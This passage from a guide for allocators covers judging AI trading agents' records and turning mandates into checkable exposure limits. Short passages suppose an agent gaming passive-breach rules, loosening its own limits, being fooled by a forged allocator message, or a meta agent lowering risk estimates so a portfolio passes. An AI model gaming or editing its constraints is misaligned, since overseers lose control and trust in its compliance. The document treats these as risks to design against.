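| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

An information ratio (IR) of 0.5 is good for a human manager, and few sustain an IR of 1. Measuring returns daily instead of monthly barely helps, because the average return over a period depends only on where the account started and finished. The formula also assumes that the same process produced the whole record, but an agent is unlikely to keep the same underlying model for four years, let alone sixteen.

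Poesis's AI Clarity strategy lost about 0.3% in October, about 0.7 percentage points less than the S&P 500, but one month is weak evidence of skill. The strategy's tracking error is unknown. If it were 6% a year, or about 1.7% a month, the *t*-statistic would be 0.4, and a manager with no skill would do at least as well in about one month out of three. The strategy can also short indexes, so its smaller loss may reflect lower market exposure rather than stock picking. An account with 30% in the index and 70% in cash would have lost about the same amount. *Goldman Sachs and Capital Group Veterans Will Open Poesis’s AI-Run Equity Strategy* gives no return for August or September, the strategy's first two months, so an allocator should ask for both.

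Poesis's week-long trial of fully autonomous agents is even weaker evidence. According to The Insider, one team of agents ran a long-term, Warren Buffett-style strategy. Even with an annualized information ratio of 1, a week of returns gives an expected *t*-statistic of 0.14.

Much bigger gains can also be luck. In October 2026, CNA's *AI-powered stock funds bet bots can pick stocks faster and better* reported that one of FINQ's AI-managed ETFs had gained 23.98% since February, against 11.0% for the S&P 500. Assuming a tracking error of 12% a year, the *t*-statistic is about 1.3. All five AI-run funds whose returns CNA listed were ahead of the index, but the list covers only funds that are still open. Several earlier AI stock-picking funds have closed, as a Morningstar analyst noted in CNA's *Israel's FINQ launches US ETFs managed solely by AI*, and some had turnover of 2,000%.

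The same selection can happen inside one firm. If a manager tests 100 agents that have no skill, there is a 90% chance that at least one will show a *t* above 2, and the best will typically reach about 2.5. Agents worsen the problem because they can write and test new strategies far faster than a human researcher. A *t* of 2 is weak evidence of skill until the allocator knows how many versions the manager discarded.

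Every trade adds information about an agent's costs, turnover and volatility, so a short record is much better evidence about these than about skill. Two months of trading can show that an agent is too expensive to run, even though it cannot show that the agent is skilled.

### Results from live trials and tests after the cutoff

The most carefully controlled results come from Cai and colleagues, who tested models on S&P 500 stocks over 44 trading days, from 2 March to 1 May 2026. This period came after every model's training cutoff. Each portfolio started with $1 million of simulated money. Six AI "analysts" scored up to 50 stocks, and another model, the constructor, decided how much of each to hold. Fixed software then enforced the limits. For comparison, the study also split the money equally among the 20 or so stocks with the best scores.

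| Constructor | Bought once, GPT-5 analysts | Bought once, DeepSeek analysts | Rebalanced daily, DeepSeek analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 7.0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.8% | 6.4% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11.1% | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8.3% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.1% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Equal weights | 7.2% | 8.0% | – |
| S&P 500 fund | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Four of the five constructors beat equal weighting with the GPT-5 analysts' scores, but none did with DeepSeek's. The rankings were unstable, with GPT-5 first in both buy-once tests and last when it traded daily. The two constructors that traded most lost 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points to costs in those two months, and both finished behind the index fund. Cai and colleagues treat all the returns as upper bounds because the simulation left out the effect of the agents' own orders on prices. They also state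 that the results are "not validated alpha", meaning they do not prove outperformance. Over 44 days, even an information ratio of 2 would give an expected *t* of only 0.8.

The University of Hong Kong's business school started a trial with live market data in April 2026. Ten models each received $100,000, the same tools and the same borrowing limit, and chose their own trades in currencies, precious metals and the S&P index. After six weeks, their results ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Alibaba's Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek, according to HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026). The announcement lists Qwen as the most profitable model but elsewhere lists Kimi K2.5 as having the strongest return. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades, and DeepSeek and Claude had substantial losses.

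A gap of 25 percentage points between the best and worst results could arise by chance. Ten unskilled traders with independent results and a yearly volatility of 24%, which is quite possible in a leveraged account, would on average show a gap that large after six weeks. HKU Business School itself warns against treating the results as a measure of long-term investment ability.

In the first season of Alpha Arena, a competition run by the firm Nof1, six models each traded six cryptocurrencies with $10,000 of real money from 18 October to 3 November 2025. AI World's *AI Agents against the Market* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's account passed $23,000 on 27 October, before every model suffered heavy losses. Qwen finished first and GPT-5 last. An allocator who funded the leader after nine days would have chosen DeepSeek just before those losses. The logs were more informative than the ranking because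 they showed several models misreading their own earlier outputs or abandoning their stated exit plans.

### Whether the product is what it claims to be

An agent's record may be genuine but partly the result of a person's decisions. Jake Nesler, a software engineer, gave an agent $100,000 of simulated money, and it made about 7% in 30 days while the S&P 500 gained roughly 4.5%. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) reports that the agent kept choosing large, safe companies and that Nesler repeatedly pushed it towards riskier trades. The return therefore partly reflected his appetite for risk.

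Some products sold as agents hardly trade. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) studied investment agents in decentralised finance (DeFi), where people trade and lend through programs on public blockchains. From more than 1,900 crypto projects labelled as AI, they picked ten prominent and varied investment agents. Only three actively traded pooled money, while two moved deposits between interest-earning products and five gave advice or simulated trades. The ten are not a representative sample, but developers of two major agent platforms also told the researchers that truly autonomous trading was rare.

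Four of the ten projects had public blockchain addresses, so anyone could see what they bought and sold, but Yu and colleagues could not tell whether software or a person had started each transaction. A broker's or custodian's statement has the same limitation.

They also found that an agent can profit while its investors lose money. Across eleven projects, the agents' treasuries had gained $34.3 million, mostly unrealized, while holders of the projects' tokens had lost $191.7 million in total. The tokens were a bet on each project's popularity and had little connection to its treasury's trades. An allocator should therefore ask for investors' returns after fees as well as the agent's returns.

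False claims about AI can break the law. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled charges against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000. The SEC said Delphia had falsely claimed that its AI used clients' data to make investment decisions. In April 2025 the SEC charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with misleading investors. It alleged that contractors were completing purchases by hand while he claimed AI was doing the work.

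To check a claim that an agent trades without staff intervention, the allocator can pick 30 past trades at random from the broker's records and ask the manager for timestamped records of the agent's inputs, its output, any changes by staff and the final order for each. If staff changed 12 of the 30, the allocator would be hiring a team that uses an agent. If they changed none, the true share of altered trades is probably below 10%.

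The allocator should also ask how much the language model contributes. When Jeon and Lee removed it from their system and kept the conventional price indicators, the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.40 to 1.14, so most of the result did not depend on the language model.

### Questions and documents to demand

Suppose the manager of the hypothetical $100 million account presents a backtest from 2018 to 2025 with an IR of 1.5, and six months of live trading with an IR of 1. The agent's model has a training cutoff of January 2026, after the whole backtest period, so the backtest is no evidence of skill despite its apparent *t* of 4.2. The live record has a *t* of only 0.7. The manager may still be worth hiring, but the allocator would have to base that decision on how the agent works, what it costs and how well the allocator can control it.

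| Ask for | Use it to |
|---|---|
| The model's version and training cutoff, with the dates of every change | Separate the clean part of the record from the contaminated part |
| Monthly returns since the first live trade, after fees, with broker or custodian statements | Find missing months and confirm that the trades took place |
| The benchmark, and proof of when the manager chose it | Rule out a benchmark picked afterwards, or one that the manager will not name, as at Abundance |
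| The number of versions tested, and the results of closed accounts | Judge how good the best result would look by luck alone |
| The recall test, run on the backtest's own companies and dates | Estimate how much of the backtest is memory |
| Results for equal weights in the same stocks, and for the system without its language model | See whether the agent adds anything |
| Turnover, trading costs and the size of the account that produced the record | Estimate costs at $100 million, where larger orders move prices more |
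| Logs for trades that the allocator picks at random | Establish who or what made the decisions |
| A signed statement of what the agent does and what staff do | Hold the firm to its marketing |

Managers may refuse to hand over prompts and logs because competitors could copy them. The allocator can offer to inspect them at the manager's office, or have an independent reviewer do so under a confidentiality agreement. Version numbers, dates and broker statements reveal almost nothing about a strategy, so the risk of copying does not justify withholding them. If a manager does withhold them, the allocator should not fund the account.

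## Writing a mandate that an agent can be held to

Once an allocator decides to fund an agent, it has to agree on a mandate with the manager. Many mandates rely on phrases such as "a diversified, conservative portfolio". The software that checks an agent's orders can only compare numbers and codes, so if the mandate doesn't define such a phrase, whoever programs the check, or the agent itself, will decide what it means.

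### Turning a clause into rules

The allocator can start from the losses it wants to avoid. People who ask for a "diversified" portfolio usually worry that one event, such as a fraud at a company or a crisis in an industry, will do too much damage. "Conservative" is harder to pin down, since the worry may be a falling market, borrowed money or shares that are difficult to sell. Suppose the allocator and manager of the invented $100 million account agree on these terms:

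| Word in the draft | Rule in the invented account |
|---|---|
| "Diversified" | No stock above 5% of the account's value, and no industry above 25% |
| "Conservative" | Gross exposure of at most 150%, and net exposure between 30% and 70% |
| "Portfolio" | Cash and US large-cap shares, meaning members of the S&P 500 on the day of the trade |

The limit on net exposure reduces losses when the market falls. With net exposure of 50%, the account would lose about 10% if the market fell by 20% and the account's stocks moved with it. Another allocator might consider gross exposure of 150% far from conservative, so a mandate that used only the word "conservative" would leave the limit open to dispute.

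A percentage is still not a complete rule, because the allocator and the manager have to be able to calculate it separately and get the same answer. Each limit therefore needs a quantity, a data source, a time of measurement, a scope and a consequence. For the 5% limit on stocks, the invented mandate might specify them as follows:

| Part | Term | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The value of all of one company's shares, held long or sold short, divided by the account's net value | Alphabet has two listed classes of share, and the agent could put 5% in each |
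| Data source | Holdings from the custodian plus the day's trades, prices from the exchange, net value from the administrator | The two sides could calculate different percentages for the same holding |
| Time | Before every order and at every market close | The agent could hold 15% in a stock at noon and 5% by the close |
| Scope | The whole account, including unfilled orders and every agent that trades for it | Two agents could each buy 4% of the same stock |
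| Consequence | The manager pays for losses from an active breach, and reports and cures a passive one | The two sides could argue about who pays after the loss |

A mandate that doesn't name the data source for a limit can lead to an expensive dispute. In 2006 a fund created by Len Blavatnik's firm, Access Industries, opened an account of about $1 billion with JPMorgan, with a 20% limit on mortgage-backed securities. JPMorgan classified securities backed by subprime home-equity loans as "asset-backed" rather than mortgage-backed. The judge said this allowed mortgage assets to reach as much as 60% of the portfolio, Private Banker International reported. He found the bank liable for breach of contract but not for negligence, according to HuffPost's *JPMorgan liable for breach of contract, not negligence* (2013). There would have been much less to dispute if the contract had named an outside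 classification and listed the categories that counted as mortgages.

Even a clear rule fails if someone enters the wrong data. An automated system at the US firm Western Asset rejected any trade that broke a client's coded limits. But according to JD Supra, the firm's compliance staff coded one new security using outside data services and information from the trading desk, without independently reviewing the offering documents. The firm bought $204 million of it for 233 accounts, including more than $90 million for 99 clients covered by ERISA, the US law on private pension plans. These clients were not permitted to hold it, and the SEC found in 2014 that the firm had waited nearly two years to tell them. A mandate should therefore name the person who classifies anything the usual source does not cover, and bar the agent from trading it until that person has classified it.

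### Portfolios that obey the limits and miss the purpose

Suppose the invented account had no industry limit. The agent could then hold twenty banks at 5% each and sell short eight companies in other industries, also at 5% each. Gross exposure would be 140% and net exposure 60%, and no stock would exceed its limit, but a banking crisis could damage every long position at once. With the 25% industry limit, the agent could hold only five banks at 5% each.

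The word "industry" needs a definition too. The invented mandate uses the Global Industry Classification Standard (GICS), a common system that sorts companies at four levels, from broad sectors to narrow sub-industries. Banks, insurers and capital-markets firms such as Goldman Sachs belong to separate industries within the financial sector. An agent could put 25% of the account in each industry and have 75% in financial companies. An allocator worried about a general financial crisis would need a limit on the sector as well.

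Agents sometimes take the largest position a limit allows. In OpenPM, the test environment built by Cai and colleagues, language models proposed 90 portfolios under a 10% limit on each stock. In 24 of them, the largest position was exactly 10%. No portfolio exceeded the limit, but an allocator should assume that an agent may hold the largest position the mandate permits in several stocks at once.

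An allocator might hope that a general statement of purpose would cover gaps in the mandate. JPMorgan managed about $1.65 billion for Ballantyne Re and put about 85% of it in mortgage-backed securities and securities backed by home-equity loans, according to its lawyers, Paul, Weiss. The guidelines allowed up to 60% in home-equity securities and up to 50% in mortgage-backed ones, according to the 2010 trial court decision on Justia. Ambac, which had guaranteed Ballantyne's notes, sued after the portfolio lost much of its value.

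The trial court dismissed the case, reasoning that a manager who follows the specific limits does not break the contract merely by failing to pursue the objective behind them. An appeal court reinstated the complaint in 2011, in a ruling published by the New York Courts, but JPMorgan's lawyers report that the bank eventually won. A statement of purpose may therefore give the allocator an unreliable argument after a loss, but it cannot block a trade order.

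A better precaution is to test the draft for weaknesses before signing it. The allocator can ask a risk consultant to search for the portfolio that obeys every limit but would lose the most in a banking crisis, a technology crash or a sudden rise in interest rates. If the consultant finds the portfolio of twenty banks, the allocator can add an industry limit while the draft is still easy to change.

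### Letting a language model write the limits

OpenPM automates the conversion from text to limits. If the user picks one of three standard words, ordinary software looks up the matching limits:

| Mandate | Largest position | Most stocks allowed | Minimum cash | Fewest stocks needed to invest the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 5% | 30 | 10% | 18 |
| Balanced | 10% | 20 | None | 10 |
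| Aggressive | 25% | 10 | None stated | 4 |

If the user writes free text instead, such as "a cautious retiree", a language model fills in the same fields once, before trading starts, and gives a confidence score. Ordinary software then adjusts every proposed portfolio until it fits the limits, so the trading models never have to interpret the original words. When the confidence score is low or the text contradicts itself, OpenPM flags the mandate and applies the balanced limits.

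Converting the text into fixed limits only once is a good design for real accounts too. If an agent reread "conservative" before each trade, its interpretation could change from day to day, and it might read the word more loosely when it had found an attractive stock. Fixed limits let the allocator inspect the interpretation before any money is at risk.

The balanced default is reasonable in a research tool, where a failed run wastes time and a poor portfolio loses only simulated money, but it isn't safe for a real account. Suppose a retiree writes that she must not lose her savings but would like to double them in two years. The contradiction triggers the default, which permits positions twice as large as the conservative limits allow and doesn't require holding any cash. The flag protects her only if someone reads it before the agent trades.

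Defaulting to the "strictest" limits can be ambiguous. OpenPM's conservative mandate, for example, has the tightest limit on position size but the loosest on the number of stocks. Taking the tightest value for each limit would permit ten stocks at 5% each, leaving half of the account in cash. If the mandate is unclear, the safest default for a new account is to make no trades until the allocator clarifies it, while an existing account can keep its previous limits.

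The confidence score also misses errors that the model makes with high confidence. The model might interpret "no more than 20 holdings" as a request for concentration when the client only wanted a short report. The manager should therefore show the allocator the finished limits and two or three portfolios they would permit, and get the allocator's signature on the limits themselves. Even OpenPM's conservative limits would permit eighteen banks, which a client could easily overlook in a list of numbers but would notice in an example portfolio.

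### Separating active from passive breaches

Suppose a stock makes up exactly 5% of the invented account and rises by 10% while everything else is flat. The account would then hold $5.5 million of the stock out of a total of $100.5 million, or about 5.5%, which is a passive breach. The agent would have to sell $475,000 of the stock to return to 5%.

If the software rejects any order that leaves a stock above 5%, it will block a sale that reduces the holding from 5.5% to 5.2%, even though the sale makes the account safer. The rule should instead forbid any trade that takes a position over the limit or enlarges one already over it. The same wording works for gross exposure and the industry limit.

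Losses can also push an account over its limit on gross exposure. Say the invented account holds $105 million of stocks long and $45 million short, so gross exposure is exactly 150%. The long positions then fall by 5% and the shorted stocks rise by 5%. The account loses $7.5 million and is now worth $92.5 million, while its positions total $147 million. Gross exposure has risen to about 159%, although the total value of the positions has fallen slightly.

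Changes in the data can also cause passive breaches. In March 2023, the firms that maintain GICS moved Visa and Mastercard from the technology sector to financials. A fund that held either stock and was near its limit on financials could have exceeded that limit overnight without any change in prices. A mandate should list reclassification as a cause of passive breaches, along with price movements and the allocator's own deposits and withdrawals.

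An agent could exploit this distinction, perhaps without anyone intending it. It could buy a volatile stock up to 4.99% of the account each time the price dipped, then let a rising price push the holding over 5%. Each breach would count as passive, even though the agent's trading had made it likely. The mandate could treat a breach as active if the agent had bought the same stock in the previous five trading days. This rule would sometimes penalise an innocent purchase, but the manager could avoid that by stopping a little short of the limit.

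### A policy statement with hard and soft terms

The experimental system of Ang and colleagues combines hard limits and soft targets in one investment policy statement (IPS). In the September 2026 version of their paper, 44 agents work in stages. One judges the state of the economy, and others estimate returns for each asset class and how the classes move together. Twenty-one agents then each build a portfolio by a different method, such as equal weighting or minimising risk. Each reviews two rival portfolios, and all of them vote. A risk officer agent reports on each portfolio's risks and compliance with the IPS but does not vote. Finally, a chief investment officer agent blends the portfolios into one and writes a memo for the investment committee.

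The table shows the terms of the IPS and the outcome of the March 2026 run, which produced a portfolio with 44.9% in equities. The benchmark is 60% equities and 40% bonds.

| Term | Bound | Type | March 2026 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted assets | 18 asset classes | Hard | Kept |
| Expected tracking error | At most 6% | Hard | 2.41% |
| Return | 3 to 4 percentage points above inflation | Soft | 6.87% expected, before inflation |
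| Volatility | 8% to 12% | Soft | 7.54% expected |
| Drawdown | At most 25% | Soft | 25.6% in a simulation of 1996 to 2026 |

The hard limits apply to the final portfolio, not to each candidate portfolio blended into it. Compliance with the IPS makes up only 15% of the score the CIO agent gives each candidate. One candidate, designed to be as different as possible from the others, had a simulated drawdown of 46.3% and still received 2.7% of the blend. This is reasonable, since adding a risky portfolio can reduce the risk of the blend, but a mandate has to specify which portfolio its limits apply to.

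Ang and colleagues use ordinary code for their system's calculations, but they assign the risk officer agent to enforce the hard limits and instruct the CIO agent to comply. OpenPM is stricter because ordinary code makes the final adjustment.

### Whether a drawdown target protects the allocator

Ang and colleagues list the 25% bound in the IPS as a "maximum drawdown limit" but then classify it as a soft target. A trustee who read only the first description could reasonably believe that the agents had to stay within 25%. The agents may exceed it when doing so better serves the IPS's "overriding objective", provided that the memo reports the miss. The CIO agent is the first to judge whether exceeding it serves that objective better, and the paper sets no limit on the size of the miss.

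There is a good argument for some flexibility. The March portfolio had too little volatility and too much simulated drawdown, and correcting either miss would have worsened the other. If the agents had scaled up the same investments until expected volatility reached 8%, the simulated drawdown would have grown to about 27%. Strictly enforcing both terms might have left the agents with no acceptable portfolio. Ang and colleagues also argue that investment committees already treat such bounds as guardrails, and that a miss calls for an explanation.

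But the explanation helps the committee only if it can still reject the portfolio. In this system, the memo goes to the committee for approval, so a miss of 0.6 percentage points is a warning. If an agent traded first and reported the miss at the end of the quarter, the same clause would give almost no protection. Ang and colleagues recognise that a committee might approve memos without scrutiny, and suggest requiring it to record a response to each miss. An allocator could also add an outer hard limit, such as a simulated drawdown of 30%, beyond which no explanation would be accepted.

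Neither bound limits what the account can lose. The 25.6% figure shows how far the portfolio's fixed weights would have fallen in past markets, and a future crash could be worse. A mandate can set a hard limit on position size but not on the real drawdown, because the agent doesn't control market prices. It can only make the fall trigger an action, for example by barring the agent from enlarging positions once the account closes 10% below its peak. This restriction may apply just as prices start to recover, but it is still a much firmer protection than a target because software can check whether the agent has obeyed it.

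### What happened when Unilever's pension fund relied on a soft bound

The best-known dispute over a soft risk limit involved human managers. Mercury Asset Management, which Merrill Lynch later took over, ran about £1 billion for the Unilever Superannuation Fund. Under an agreement that started in 1997, Mercury aimed to beat a benchmark by 1% a year over periods of at least three years, and "in normal circumstances" its return was not expected to be more than 3% below the benchmark in any four successive quarters, according to a Mondaq briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith.

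In 1997 the portfolio returned 9.9%, compared with 17.8% for its benchmark (PLANSPONSOR's *In Depth*, 2001). Unilever's trustee dismissed Mercury in March 1998 and later sued for £130 million, alleging negligence and breach of contract.

The agreement did not state how certain Mercury had to be of staying within 3%. In *Performance Targets Questioned in Unilever Suit*, Klein (2001) reports that Unilever wanted 95% certainty, or at most one miss in twenty years. Mercury's head of risk control, Peter Stanyer, said the industry standard was no more than one miss in six. Mercury had also assumed that its managers would beat the benchmark by 1% a year, and Stanyer conceded the risk was higher without this assumption.

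These differences substantially changed the permitted risk. If returns relative to the benchmark follow a normal distribution, the largest permitted tracking error is the gap between the assumed average and −3%, divided by 1.645 if one miss in twenty is allowed or by 0.967 if one in six is allowed.

| Assumed average outperformance | One miss in twenty | One miss in six |
|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | 1.8% | 3.1% |
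| 1% a year | 2.4% | 4.1% |

The same sentence could therefore justify a tracking error of 1.8% or one more than twice as large. The agreement also measured performance over any four successive quarters, while Mercury calculated its risk by calendar year. Three years contain three calendar years but nine overlapping four-quarter periods, so the agreement gave the fund more chances to fall short.

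The agreement also did not specify which goal came first. Carol Galley, a senior Mercury executive, conceded that the firm had put more emphasis on higher returns than on limiting risk, Klein reported in *Galley* (2001). Mercury's risk staff had reviewed the positions of the fund manager, Alistair Lennard, and judged them appropriate provided the firm had confidence in him. According to Just Food, the judge asked Stanyer whether he was arguing that a better driver is more justified in doing 90mph than 70mph. A manager whose agent has had a good year could make the same argument to an allocator.

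Even the hard limit on individual stocks was looser than it looked. Lennard testified that he could have held as few as 12 stocks, with up to 5% in each (Griffiths, *Lennard says Unilever contract endorsed him*, 2001). Twelve holdings of 5% make only 60%, so the limit presumably applied to the whole £1 billion, of which Lennard ran £600 million. If so, one stock could have made up 8.3% of his portfolio. He never held fewer than 37 stocks, but the limit on single stocks did not prevent him from having 42% in the industrial sector.

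During the trial, the judge called the idea of a target under the agreement "pretty nebulous", and a former trustee admitted that the obligation was unclear, as Klein reported in *Judge Says Unilever Targets "Nebulous"*. Merrill Lynch settled in December 2001 for a reported £70 million without admitting liability, so the court never ruled on the clause. The law firm CMS argues that a performance objective is not a guarantee, and that a client has to prove negligence as well as poor results. People expected similar claims to follow, but CMS knew of only one that had recovered any money.

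Unilever's trustee could have avoided much of the argument by limiting risk directly. For example, the agreement could have capped expected tracking error at 1.8%, with an independent firm calculating it each week on the assumption of no outperformance. Under the normal distribution, a tracking error of 1.8% gives a one-in-twenty chance of missing the 3% bound in any given four quarters. An agent's orders can be checked against such a cap before they are sent, but not against a phrase like "in normal circumstances".

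### Who may change the terms

The allocator's board or trustees approve changes to the IPS. A mandate is a contract between the allocator and the manager, so changing it should require the written consent of a named person on each side. The manager's compliance staff can then update the coded limits and rerun the example portfolios to check that the software accepts and rejects the right ones. The engineers who develop the agent should not be able to edit the coded limits, because they may be under pressure to improve its returns.

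The agent may propose a change to its mandate but must not be able to make one. An agent pursuing returns will often find that a looser limit permits a more attractive portfolio, so its incentive to loosen the limit is strongest when the limit matters. If the agent could change limits, an outsider could also deceive it with a forged message from the allocator that raised the stock limit to 20%. Amendments should therefore go through a separate system and apply only to later trades, so that nobody can excuse an existing breach by raising the limit.

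Ang and colleagues follow part of this approach by barring their "meta agent", which rewrites the other agents' code, from editing the IPS. This may leave a gap, because expected tracking error depends on estimates of how assets move together. Suppose a portfolio has an expected tracking error of 6.5%, above the 6% limit, and the meta agent revises the method so that every tracking error estimate falls by a tenth. The same portfolio, now estimated at 5.85%, passes under the unchanged limit. The allocator should therefore protect the formulas and data behind each limit as strictly as the limit itself, and have someone independent of the agent calculate the result.

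## Setting exposure limits

The hypothetical $100 million account has limits on single stocks, industries, and gross and net exposure. Each limit measures only one aspect of risk, so the agent can comply with it and still take other risks. The table gives formulas for these limits and for others that allocators commonly add.

| Limit | Formula | Mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Value of one company's shares ÷ account value | Collapse of one company |
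| Industry | Total positions in one industry ÷ account value | A shock to one industry |
| Gross exposure | (Long + short) ÷ account value | Large bets on both sides |
| Net exposure | (Long − short) ÷ account value | A fall in the whole market |
| Leverage | All exposure, including the assets underlying derivatives, ÷ account value | Borrowing, open or hidden |
| Tracking error | Standard deviation of (account return − benchmark return) | Straying from the benchmark |
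| Value at risk (VaR) | 2.33 × daily volatility, for one day at 99% | Large but fairly ordinary losses |
| Expected shortfall | Average loss on the days beyond VaR | Rare, severe losses |
| Liquidity | Position ÷ (share of daily volume the account can sell × daily volume) | Holdings that take too long to sell |
| Turnover | The smaller of a year's purchases and sales ÷ average account value | Trading costs |
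| Drawdown | 1 − (current value ÷ highest value so far) | Losses that build up gradually |

### Position and industry limits

Under a 5% cap, the account loses at most 5% of its value if a company it holds long goes bankrupt. The cap gives less protection on short positions because a share price can rise without limit. If the example account sells $5 million of a stock short and the price triples, it loses $10 million. An allocator could set a lower cap for shorts, such as 2%.

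Some mandates also limit the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared weights. Twenty equal positions have an HHI of 20 × 0.05², or 0.05. An HHI limit can be redundant when the mandate also caps each position. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a set of tests for investment agents, includes a conservative sample mandate with a 4% cap on each stock and an HHI limit of 0.08. In an account without shorts or borrowing, the 4% cap keeps the HHI at or below 0.04, so the account can't reach the HHI limit without first breaking the cap.

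An industry limit has to specify whether short positions offset long ones. If they did in the invented account, the agent could hold $65 million of banks long and $40 million short, which is a net 25%, and still lose heavily by picking the wrong banks. Industries can also fall together. Chipmakers, electric utilities, makers of electrical equipment and software companies all benefit from spending on data centres, and an agent could hold 25% of the account in each. The allocator can instead cap the loss in a named scenario, for example by requiring that the account lose no more than 10% if all data-centre suppliers fall 40%.

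### Gross exposure, net exposure and leverage

Net exposure doesn't account for differences in how sensitive stocks are to the market. Beta measures this sensitivity, and a stock with a beta of 1.5 tends to fall 15% when the market falls 10%. Suppose the agent manages a $100 million account, holds $100 million of stocks with a beta of 1.5 and shorts $50 million with a beta of 0.6. Gross exposure is 150% and net exposure is 50%, both within the invented mandate. If the market falls 20%, the long positions lose $30 million and the shorts gain only $6 million, so the account loses 24%. Based on net exposure alone, the expected loss would be about 10%. A limit on the account's beta, such as 0.3 to 0.7, would rule out this portfolio, though betas are estimates and can rise in a crisis.

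For an account that holds only shares and cash, leverage is the same as gross exposure. The two differ once a mandate allows derivatives, since a $5 million deposit can support futures on $50 million of shares. Some securities also have leverage built in. A $5 million holding in an ETF that triples an index's daily moves counts as $5 million under a simple position limit but gains or loses about as much in a day as $15 million invested in the index.

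Language models do not appear especially likely to borrow. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, replayed the US markets of 2020, 2022 and 2026 for agents built on several models. In one experiment, three models had margin accounts that allowed gross exposure of up to 200%. None used the leverage, and their average gross exposure was 47%. The highest exposure, 125%, came from price movements between decisions. An agent instructed to reach a high return might still borrow, so this result is a poor reason to leave out a leverage limit.

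How much an agent invests can matter more for limiting losses than how it spreads the money. When Wang told one model to keep half its account in cash, the account's maximum drawdown shrank by 18.4 percentage points. A 25% cap on each stock reduced drawdown by 3.0 points, which could have been chance. The test used only nine stocks and index funds, with six pairs of runs for each rule, and the rules were instructions in a prompt that the agent could have ignored.

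### Tracking error

The effect of a tracking error limit depends heavily on the benchmark. Suppose the invented account has net exposure of 50% and its benchmark is the S&P 500, with a yearly volatility (the standard deviation of its returns) of 16%. Having only half the benchmark's market exposure would produce a tracking error of about 8%, even if the agent's stock picks added no risk. A benchmark of half S&P 500 and half Treasury bills would remove this source of tracking error.

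Tracking error also ignores steady losses. An account that trails its benchmark by exactly 0.2% every month has a tracking error of zero.

If the tracking error limit applies to past returns, an agent can stay close to the benchmark for months and then place a large bet without breaching the limit. Suppose it matches the benchmark for eleven months and trails it by 5 percentage points in the twelfth. The standard deviation of the twelve monthly differences is 1.44%, or 5.0% a year after multiplying by √12. A $100 million account would have trailed its benchmark by $5 million in one month while staying within a 6% limit. The allocator should therefore apply the limit to the tracking error expected from current holdings, which would have risen as soon as the agent placed the bet.

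### Value at risk and expected shortfall

If the invented account has a yearly volatility of 12%, its daily volatility is 12% ÷ √252, or 0.76%, because a year has about 252 trading days. Under a normal distribution, the one-day 99% VaR is

2.33 × 0.76% ≈ 1.76%, or $1.76 million.

The account should lose more than its VaR on about one day in 100, or two to three days a year. Expected shortfall measures the average loss on those days, which VaR does not. Under a normal distribution, it is about 2.67 times daily volatility, or $2.01 million.

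The two measures are close here only because a normal distribution has few extreme losses. Suppose a strategy earns $20,000 on 199 days out of 200 and loses $10 million on the other. Its 99% VaR shows no loss, because the loss happens on only 0.5% of days. The worst 1% of the 200 days are the day of the loss and one day with the usual gain, so expected shortfall is $4.99 million. An agent could adopt this strategy under a VaR limit, but not under a $3 million limit on expected shortfall.

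These losses must be estimated from past data, which may not include a disaster. Shares in a company that has agreed to a takeover usually move very little, but can fall 30% in a day if regulators block the deal. An agent could put 5% of the account into each of several such companies. If no deal had failed in the period used for the estimate, both measures would make the portfolio look safe. Calm markets cause a similar problem, because measured risk falls and the limits then let the agent enlarge its positions shortly before a crash. The allocator can require a second calculation that always includes a bad period, such as 2008 or March 2020.

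### Liquidity, turnover and drawdown

Suppose the example mandate also allowed smaller companies, and the account held $5 million of a stock that trades $20 million a day. If the agent sells no more than 10% of daily volume, to avoid pushing the price down, it can sell $2 million a day and needs 2.5 days to sell the whole holding. Simulations like the one by Cai and colleagues are little help in choosing this limit because they ignore how orders affect prices.

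One day of unusually high volume can make a stock look easier to sell than it is. If four days of $20 million in trading are followed by one of $120 million after an earnings report, the five-day average is $40 million, and the same holding appears to take only 1.25 days to sell. An agent that trades on news will often buy at such times. Using the median of the last 60 days removes most of this distortion, but volume may still fall sharply in a crisis.

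Turnover limits mostly protect against trading costs. If a $100 million account turns over 20 times a year and each sale and repurchase costs 0.1%, it pays about $2 million a year. Agents can easily trade that much. Wang found that when a language model ranked stocks by the tone of their news, 82% of the top group changed each day. A cost of 0.027% on each purchase and sale would have erased the ranking's advantage.

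The usual formula for turnover takes the smaller of purchases and sales, so an agent that spends $40 million of cash on new stocks and sells nothing has a turnover of zero. An agent under a yearly turnover limit can also use its whole allowance in January and then be unable to sell in March. Monthly limits, with an exemption for trades that reduce risk, work better.

Ordinary bad luck often sets off a drawdown trigger. An account with 12% volatility and average growth of 6% a year has slightly more than an even chance of falling 10% from a peak within a year. If a 10% drawdown automatically closed every position, the allocator would probably have to restart the agent within two years even if nothing was wrong with it. Forced selling can also come at a bad time. In Wang's replay of 2020, agents without any such rule had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at its low and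 only 42% by the end of June, after most of the rebound.

The definition of the peak matters too. If the mandate resets it every January, an agent can lose 9% a year without reaching a 10% trigger, and after three years the account will be down about 25%.

### Limits on speed

Most of these limits restrict the portfolio that an agent may hold, and would allow it to reach a bad one very quickly. Human managers rarely need a speed limit because they take time to decide and place each order. For an agent, the allocator should ask how much exposure it could add before someone stopped it:

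new exposure = exposure added per minute × minutes until the halt takes effect

If the hypothetical account's agent can add $2 million in positions a minute and a halt takes 15 minutes, it can add $30 million before it stops. A 3% move against those positions would then cost $0.9 million. If gross exposure started at 120%, it would reach 150% without crossing the account's limit.

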